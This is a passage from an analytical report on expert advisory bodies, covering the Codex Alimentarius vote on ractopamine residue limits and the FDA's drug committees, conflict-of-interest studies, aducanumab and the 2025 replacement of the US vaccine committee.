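None of these rules would have kept India in the treaty, because India left over an attack rather than a dispute about a dam. Drafters could make leaving more expensive, for example by requiring each country to deposit money that it would forfeit, but a government that foresees wanting to leave may then refuse to sign. National regulators have more leverage because a company that rejects their decisions usually has to give up the market, whereas India can stop attending hearings and still use the river.

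## The vote on ractopamine in international food standards

Governments set international food standards in the Codex Alimentarius Commission, and a separate expert committee advises them on safety. This division of work was clearer than in the dispute between India and Pakistan, who argued for years about which body should hear their case. The expert committee told the governments how much ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, people could safely eat in meat. The governments then argued for four more years before adopting limits on ractopamine residues by 69 votes to 67.

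### The experts, the governments and trade law

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO) created the Commission in 1963. For drugs in meat, it relies on the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent scientists. JECFA estimates how much of a drug a person can safely eat every day and recommends maximum residue limits. A specialist committee of governments considers these limits. In the eighth and last step of the process, the Commission decides whether to adopt them.

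Codex standards are voluntary, but they matter in trade disputes. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules in force since 1995, a national food safety measure is presumed lawful if it follows a Codex standard. A country that wants a stricter measure needs a scientific justification. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explains that a Codex limit for ractopamine would therefore make it easier for the United States and other exporters to challenge countries that banned the drug.

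### How JECFA calculated a safe amount

Ractopamine acts on the same receptors as adrenaline, so JECFA worried mainly about its effects on the heart. In 1992 it lacked the data to set a safe intake. When it tried again in 2004, it relied chiefly on a study of six volunteers, which Ungemach describes in *Ractopamine (addendum)*. The volunteers took single doses, two days apart, ranging from 67 to 597 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. Some felt their hearts pounding at 200 or more. The researchers measured minor effects at 133 and none at 67.

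1. JECFA started from the dose of 67 micrograms.
2. It divided this by 10 because people differ, and by another 5 to protect sensitive people and allow for the small study. The result, 1.34, became 1 after rounding. A person who weighs 60 kilograms could therefore eat 60 micrograms a day.
3. It recommended limits of 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle or fat, 40 for liver and 90 for kidney.
4. It checked the limits against a daily diet of 300 grams of muscle, 100 of liver, 50 of kidney and 50 of fat. Meat at the limits would contain 12 micrograms of ractopamine itself, or about 50 counting the substances it breaks down into. Both figures are below 60.

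The safe intake depended heavily on which study was used. Dogs showed no effect at 2 micrograms per kilogram but showed one at 50, the next dose tested. With the usual safety factor of 100 for animal studies, the dog result would have given a safe intake of 0.02 micrograms per kilogram, a fiftieth of JECFA's figure. JECFA thought monkeys, which tolerated 125 micrograms per kilogram, were a better guide to people. It was reasonable to prefer human data to data from either animal, but there was very little of it.

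### Objections about sensitive people and lungs

In EFSA's *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009), a panel at the EU's food safety agency agreed with JECFA that the drug was unlikely to cause cancer. But it rejected the volunteer study as a basis for setting any safe intake. The researchers had meant the study only to help them choose doses for a larger trial, and the volunteers knew what they were taking. The panel could not rule out an effect even at the lowest dose, and it thought a safety factor of 50 gave sensitive people too little protection. It refused to suggest a larger factor because, with so many uncertainties, any number would be more or less arbitrary.

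JECFA's secretariat replied that the experts had considered all the relevant studies and that the monkey data supported their figure. It also told the Commission in 2011 that EFSA had reviewed JECFA's published evaluation rather than the raw data. That is hard to reconcile with EFSA's opinion, in which the panel stated that the manufacturer had supplied the original study reports. The opinion also includes the panel's own analysis of how individual volunteers responded.

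The two panels disagreed mainly about whether six volunteers were enough, and less about what had happened to them. This is a question of inductive risk, or how much evidence to require given the consequences of being wrong, and more analysis of the same six people could not settle it.

China raised a different problem, which was high residues in pig lungs, a food many people in China eat. Its scientists had found these residues after feeding ractopamine to pigs, including local breeds. Four of the five experts JECFA asked to review the data worked in countries that were then in the EU, so it is hard to argue that the exporting countries had filled the group with their supporters.

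In the calculations published in FAO (2010), the standard diet contained only about 31 micrograms of ractopamine a day, even with the highest residues from the three main Chinese studies. When 200 grams of kidney replaced the usual liver and kidney, intake exceeded the safe level on about half of the simulated days. With 300 grams of lung instead, the estimated daily intake was too high in two of the three studies, and the worst simulated days in one study reached 20 times the safe intake, or 20 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. That is still below the 67 micrograms per kilogram that had no measured effect on the volunteers, but it would leave little of the safety margin.

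The experts confirmed the limits for muscle, liver, kidney and fat, and said that lung might need specific measures. In 2011, JECFA's secretary told the Commission that the lung residues "did not indicate a health concern", partly because people eat lung instead of other meat. This reassurance went further than the experts' report, because their model had already replaced liver and kidney with lung. China said it could consider the limits once someone had fully assessed the risk from lungs.

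### From deadlock to a two-vote majority

In 2007, before it raised doubts about the volunteer study, the EU told the specialist committee that it could not support the limits because EU law banned such drugs for growth promotion. The committee noted that this was not a scientific argument and sent the limits to the Codex Commission. The EU then asked EFSA to look for scientific grounds for concern.

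*EU Opposition to Maximum Residue Levels (MRLs) for Ractopamine in Codex* (2012), a paper by the American Institute in Taiwan, in effect the US embassy there, accuses the EU of seeking a scientific rationale for a position it already held. The order of events supports the accusation. But a study of six people is weak evidence, whatever its critics' motives.

The Commission received the limits in 2008 and failed to agree on them year after year. In 2010 the chair formed a group to look for a compromise, but it found none. The group had 11 members, including the United States, the EU and China, and drug manufacturers and consumer groups each had an observer.

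Codex rules allow a vote only after members have made every effort to reach consensus. The United States asked for a vote on the ractopamine limits in 2011, and members then argued about whether they had tried hard enough to agree, according to the official record reproduced by the University of Reading (2011). They decided by secret ballot not to vote on the limits. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) gives the count as 68 to 59.

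Ghana asked again in July 2012. This time members agreed by 68 to 64 to hold a vote, then adopted the limits by 69 to 67, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports that seven members abstained.

### Which objections counted

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets out its rules on such disputes in its *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science*. Standards must rest on sound science, but members may also consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. If members agree on how much health protection is needed but disagree about other matters, those who object may decline to accept a standard without necessarily preventing its adoption.

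Under separate criteria, these other factors must not affect the scientific basis of the risk assessment. For a worldwide standard, members should consider only factors that can be accepted worldwide.

| Objection to ractopamine | Kind of question | What Codex did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Six volunteers are too few | Mixed | JECFA judged the evidence sufficient |
| Residues in lungs may be too high | Factual, at first | JECFA left lung for further work |
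| The drug may harm pigs | Factual, then normative | Outside JECFA's task |
| Farmers shouldn't use drugs only to promote growth | Normative | No agreement that it counted |
| Consumers don't want the drug in their meat | Factual, then normative | No agreement that it counted |

Supporters relied on the principle of sound science and pointed out that JECFA had reviewed the limits three times. Opponents replied that the Commission manages risk and so should also consider consumers' concerns. The requirement that such factors be accepted worldwide made it difficult for opponents to win this argument. An exporting country that thought animal welfare irrelevant could cite its own disagreement as proof that the factor was not accepted worldwide. The rule therefore tended to exclude the values that members disagreed about.

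The rules also gave the EU a reason to present its objections as scientific. If it had accepted that the meat was safe and objected only to the farming method, other members could have told it to stand aside. Its doubts about safety gave it a stronger reason to keep blocking the limits.

Supporters also made arguments that went beyond science and did not show that the residues were safe. They argued that without the limits it would be harder to meet the world's growing demand for food, and that further delay would undermine JECFA.

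Animal welfare is partly a scientific subject. EFSA notes that the American label for ractopamine in pigs had to carry a warning about a greater risk of "downer" syndrome, in which exhausted animals cannot get up. Researchers can measure how often this happens, but JECFA's task was to assess the meat, so "science" in this dispute effectively meant science about human health.

### What countries did next

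The day after the vote, the EU restated its strong opposition to the limits in the European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012). It kept its ban, which covers imported meat. In October its agriculture ministers formally regretted the two-vote margin. A draft of their conclusions, the Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012), called for exporting countries to keep a separate ractopamine-free supply for Europe. The draft cited scientific uncertainty and ethical concerns about animals.

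China also kept its ban despite the Codex limits. In 2019 the American meat company Tyson and the American subsidiary of Brazil's JBS said they would stop accepting pigs fed ractopamine, largely so that they could sell pork to China. Taiwan, by contrast, announced plans in August 2012 to allow ractopamine residues in imported beef, according to Alemanno and Capodieci.

The vote therefore established an international standard but did not require countries to import meat produced with ractopamine. Exporters gained a stronger legal argument, because a standard adopted by a two-vote margin has the same status in WTO law as a unanimous one. They would still have had to bring a case against the EU and win it.

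Burkard (2012) argues in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission* that the link with trade law turned a group of food safety officials who decided by consensus into a body that increasingly votes. He warns that this change may undermine the legitimacy of its standards. But the practice of seeking consensus had let opponents block the ractopamine limits for four years after JECFA had answered the main safety question.

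### Zilpaterol

The same argument began over zilpaterol, a related drug for cattle, before JECFA had assessed it. In 2012 the EU and others opposed asking for an assessment, saying it would waste time because the EU would block any limits. The United States objected to judging a drug before seeing the evidence, and the Codex Commission put zilpaterol on JECFA's list of drugs to assess.

Governments again failed to agree despite JECFA's assessment. In 2022 the Commission's chair proposed a temporary change to the procedure that would have allowed final adoption of the limits that year. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2022), the change needed a two-thirds majority if members did not agree on it. The University of Reading (2022) reports that members voted to advance the limits to the next stage but rejected the procedural change.

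The chair then consulted nearly 90 members but found no consensus (Leprêtre, 2024), and the Commission adopted the limits by vote on 28 November 2023. USDA (2023) describes the majority as wide, so this standard is less open to the complaint that a couple of votes decided it. But adoption came 11 years after the argument over JECFA's list, and expert advice and a larger majority did not end the disagreement about using drugs to make animals grow. Countries can still choose not to put the limits into law, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

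### Whether the scientific label helped exporters

Calling the ractopamine dispute scientific helped the exporting countries because it let them treat JECFA's answer on residues as settling the whole dispute. The American delegates reported that the scientific issues "have been resolved", apart from a residue limit for lung, and that the opposition was mainly non-scientific. The head of the American Feed Industry Association, who had joined the US delegation, praised the vote for stopping countries from using "legislative and/or social factors" to impede the process, according to Petfood Industry's *AFIA applauds adoption of feed additive max residue limits*.

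There is good reason to restrict value objections in trade, because protectionists would soon use values as a pretext if any government could block a standard by citing them. The EU and China produced about 70% of the world's pork, and their farmers could benefit from keeping out cheaper meat. But this risk is a reason to examine such objections openly rather than exclude them. Consumers International's *The Role of Science and "Other Factors" in Codex Decisions* (1998) had argued long before the vote that risk assessments also contain value judgements. JECFA's extra safety factor of 5 is a clear example.

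Treating the dispute as scientific may also have deprived the EU of its best defence. In 2014 WTO judges accepted that public concern about seal welfare could justify a ban on seal products, although they found fault with how the EU applied its ban. The EU could try a similar animal welfare defence of its ractopamine ban. But by insisting that the meat might be unsafe, it invited exporters to challenge the ban under the food safety rules, where it would have to defend the ban with scientific evidence.

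## Drug and vaccine advisory committees in the United States

Committees of outside experts in the United States vote on enough drugs for researchers to measure how often regulators follow their advice. The FDA, the US drug regulator, departed from its committees' advice in about a fifth of cases between 2008 and 2015. Researchers have also compared thousands of votes with the experts' ties to drug companies and found a modest link. In 2025 the government became the main threat to the independence of one committee, the panel on vaccines, when the health secretary dismissed all its members.

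### How the FDA uses its committees

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, on subjects such as cancer drugs and medical devices. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, describes most of their process.

1. The FDA usually invites nominations for members, but the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can also appoint people directly. Members serve for up to four years, and either official can remove them sooner. The FDA can add temporary members for a single meeting.
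2. Before each meeting, members declare relevant investments, grants, contracts and relationships. If someone has a financial conflict, the FDA can exclude them or grant a waiver. It may grant one if it needs the person's expertise more than it fears the conflict, or if the interest is too small to matter. It must publish the waiver and its reasons at least 15 days before the meeting.
3. FDA staff write the questions. Some ask whether to approve a drug, and others ask only whether it works or is safe.
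4. The committee hears from the company, FDA staff and the public, and may then vote.
5. The FDA decides. The vote does not bind it.

The third step is to decide whether each question is one of fact, policy or both. The FDA often asks its experts whether a trial showed a benefit, which is a factual question, and also whether to approve the drug, which is a mixed one because the answer depends on how much risk patients should accept.

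Waivers for financial conflicts have become uncommon. The FDA's painkiller committees held 17 meetings between June 2018 and May 2025, and the FDA invited members 496 times. Members stayed out 15 times, and the FDA granted one waiver, to someone who owned $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. But outsiders can't check how the FDA makes these decisions. It withdrew its published guidance on financial conflicts in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026, although a 2012 law requires such guidance.

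### Do industry ties change votes?

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting expert declared a financial conflict. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure.

The voting analysis used one yes-or-no question about a particular product from each of 76 meetings. It compared the votes of members who had conflicts of interest with those of colleagues at the same meeting who didn't. This comparison used at most 23 meetings, because unanimous votes provide no information about differences between the two groups.

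| Member's tie | Meetings | Relative likelihood of voting for the drug | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the drug's maker | 11 | 0.74 | 0.39 to 1.39 |
| To a competitor | 18 | 1.20 | 1.12 to 1.28 |
| To either | 23 | 1.10 | 1.03 to 1.17 |

Members with any tie were therefore about 10% more likely to vote for the drug. The estimate for ties to the maker is too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. The result for ties to competitors is surprising, because a member with a stake in a rival might have a reason to vote no. Lurie and colleagues suggest that any tie may indicate a friendlier attitude to the industry.

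The study also recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts of interest. Support for the drug fell at 31 meetings and rose at 8, but the outcome never changed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, the FDA's supporters took the study as proof that the agency's conflict rules were working.

In 2005, at a meeting outside the study, FDA advisers considered three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors. Advisers who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% among the other advisers. Without the paid consultants' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

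Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the sponsor, the company seeking a favourable decision, from those who also had ties to its competitors. Her odds ratios compare each group's odds of voting yes with those of members who had no ties. The last column converts these ratios into percentages for a hypothetical question on which 60% of members without ties vote yes.

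| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16, not statistically significant | 64% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Someone who works with several rival companies has less reason to favour one of them, which may explain the difference. But a small bias could still exist even if the result isn't statistically significant. Ties to competing companies also offer less protection against bias when a panel advises on rules for a whole industry. The technology company employees on the UN's AI panel, for example, work for rivals that may all prefer lenient rules.

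An effect of this size would rarely decide a vote. If three of a committee's 13 members had ties only to the sponsor, and each was nine percentage points more likely to vote yes, the drug would gain about a quarter of a vote on average.

### What the correlations cannot prove

Neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind. Companies tend to hire experts who already like their approach, so the same opinion could lead to both the consulting fee and the favourable vote. A specialist who has worked with a drug may also know something that other members don't. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what the experts thought before they took the money.

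The studies could also understate the problem, because the FDA excludes some people with serious conflicts before they can vote, and Lurie and colleagues could count only the ties that members disclosed. A vote for the sponsor isn't necessarily wrong, since some drugs deserve approval.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a review of 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022, found mixed evidence that committee members' conflicts affected their votes. The evidence on members of the public who speak at meetings was much more consistent. Speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose their conflicts but doesn't require it, and drug companies pay some of them to travel to the meetings.

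### How often the FDA overrules its experts

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA's final action differed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of cases. The FDA was more restrictive than the committee in three-quarters of those disagreements, for example by refusing a drug the committee had supported, and less restrictive in the rest.

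The FDA disagreed with its advisory committees more often when committee members were divided, and in decisions about product safety rather than new approvals. Members' conflicts of interest were not associated with these disagreements, so the FDA does not seem to have been systematically correcting for biased committees.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found closer agreement, with 88% of the FDA's actions matching the votes. But the direction of disagreement differed. According to a summary in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, the FDA approved drugs more often than its committees recommended, and it seldom consulted them again before approving a drug they had rejected.

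Both studies can be right. Zhang and colleagues included medical devices, and their data ended six years before the other study's. Daval and colleagues also considered the time since the vote, so they may have counted drugs that the FDA first refused but approved years later.

High agreement doesn't prove that the committees influence the FDA, because both may interpret the same trial results the same way. The FDA also chooses which drugs to refer, who sits on the committee and what to ask it.

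### Aducanumab

The FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, in June 2021, seven months after its advisory committee had found the evidence unconvincing. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted that they would fail. It then analysed fuller data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than patients on a placebo. It found no benefit in the other trial, which had the same design.

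The FDA first asked the committee whether the successful trial, viewed without regard to the failed one, provided strong evidence that the drug worked. One member said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. The FDA also asked whether, given the other evidence, the successful trial could serve as the main proof of effectiveness. Nobody said yes, ten said no and one was uncertain.

The FDA then used a different legal route, accelerated approval, which allows it to approve a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. But the FDA had not asked the committee whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients, and an official had said at the meeting that the agency wasn't using amyloid in that way. Three committee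 members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later worked on the study by Daval and colleagues.

Part of the FDA's decision was a value judgement for a public authority to make. Patients with a fatal disease and few treatments may reasonably accept weaker evidence, even for a drug that caused brain swelling in about a third of people on the high dose. But the link between amyloid and patients' health was a factual question. The FDA could have taken it back to the committee, but answered it alone after the experts had rejected the original case for approval.

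In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage of aducanumab to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen announced that it would abandon the drug. Two later drugs that remove amyloid slowed the disease modestly, which gives the FDA's theory some support. The agency consulted committees about both drugs, and they voted unanimously in favour.

### The replacement of the vaccine committee

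The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Recommendations that the CDC adopts affect what insurers cover. ACIP also decides which vaccines the government provides through a programme for children who might otherwise go without them. According to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), ACIP's members consider values, cost and fairness as well as benefits and harms. The committee therefore answers questions of both fact and policy.

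In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist, dismissed all 17 members. He said the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. He also complained that, without the dismissals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

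The evidence for the first reason was weak. Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, found in a later study that the share of ACIP members reporting conflicts had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. The second reason is an argument against staggered terms, which are meant to stop one administration from replacing a whole committee at once.

The new committee soon changed its advice. In September 2025 it recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change*). It later voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, and to leave the choice to parents and doctors if the mother tested negative. Kevin Ault, a former member, told CIDRAP that the committee had focused on a single study and ignored dozens of others (*New ACIP charter could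 allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*). In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, without an ACIP vote.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled that Kennedy had broken a law requiring advisory committees to be balanced and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving, set aside the new committee's votes and blocked the January cuts.

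The administration appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, one appeal judge said Murphy had not explained why the law allowed that remedy. The government's lawyer argued that the order kept ACIP from meeting, because a court might block any new members too.

ACIP had not met since the March ruling. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a conference that fall that this left nobody to update advice on seasonal vaccines or to consider an extra early dose during a measles outbreak. Medical societies published their own recommendations, but they could not decide what the federal programme covered. The court had undone the new committee's decisions, but now old recommendations stayed in force by default and new ones had to wait.

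Kennedy's department rewrote ACIP's charter in June 2026. The department said the new text clarified the committee's role and made it more accountable. Critics told CIDRAP that the charter shifted the committee's focus away from vaccines and did nothing to fix the legal problems. The department is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December.

Kennedy could have changed vaccine policy, as an elected government is entitled to do, without dismissing the committee's 17 members. He could have openly rejected their advice, as the FDA did with aducanumab. Kennedy could point out that the previous administration had appointed all 17, but replacing the people who assessed the evidence made it hard for the public to tell an expert finding from the government's preference. Together with the court's ruling on the appointments, this makes a strong case that the government had captured the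 committee.

### Fewer meetings and new kinds of panel

Daval and colleagues found that the FDA has consulted its committees less often over time. Researchers whose work appears in RAPS's *FDA’s use of adcomms prior to drug approval* questioned whether the agency has stable, public criteria for deciding which drugs to refer. An agency that expects an awkward vote can avoid both the vote and a recorded disagreement by not holding a meeting.

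The FDA has also held "expert panels", which its officials say are not subject to the law on advisory committees. That law contains the balance requirement that the medical groups used against Kennedy. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees where the law allowed. These representatives had no vote, so the change probably did little to reduce bias in the results.

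In July 2026 an FDA panel considered easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with Kennedy's followers. Some of its members promoted such products, according to *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026), and FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest. The panel narrowly supported wider use of four peptides despite little good evidence that they were safe or effective (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

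In September the FDA announced a national campaign to recruit more scientists and consumer representatives. Better recruitment would give officials more candidates, but they would still choose the committee members.

### Safeguards for panel members

The EU's scientific panel on AI has stricter conflict rules than the FDA's committees, but it is also exposed to pressure from the authority it advises.

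| Safeguard | FDA committees | EU scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Up to four years, but officials can remove members early | Two years, renewable by the Commission |
| Outside nomination | Usually, but officials can bypass it | Open applications, but the Commission selects |
| Conflicts | Disclosure, then exclusion or a waiver | No jobs with AI providers, and public declarations |
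| Reasons for overruling | The FDA must record the reasons for its decision | The AI Office can close an alert without giving any |

Fixed terms protect experts only if officials need a good reason to dismiss them early. Members of ACIP, the vaccine committee, had four-year terms but were dismissed anyway. A law could require proof of misconduct or a serious conflict of interest before a dismissal. It could also keep existing members in office until an independent check had confirmed their replacements' qualifications. With such a law, ACIP could have kept meeting while the courts considered the new appointments.

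A minister would find it harder to fill a panel with supporters if outside bodies nominated the candidates. Scientific societies, for example, could draw up a shortlist for the minister to choose from. But the societies may have industry funding or strong views, so several nominating bodies would be safer than one. The balance requirement was the safeguard that worked against Kennedy, because outsiders could enforce it in court, though it took them nine months.

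A duty to publish reasons adds little work and leaves the final decision with the government. The government should have to say whether it disputes the experts' findings or accepts them but weighs the risks differently. If it relies on a new factual claim, as the FDA did with amyloid, it should have to ask the panel about that claim first.

Excluding everyone with a conflict can remove expertise that a panel needs. In 2005 an FDA committee had no cardiologist present when it considered whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict. But Lurie and colleagues found that 7 of 16 committees kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, so the FDA could probably have avoided many conflicts by searching harder. Pham-Kanter's results suggest that exclusions should start with people who advise only the company under review. If a panel needs such a person's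 expertise, it can hear their evidence in public and leave the vote to others.
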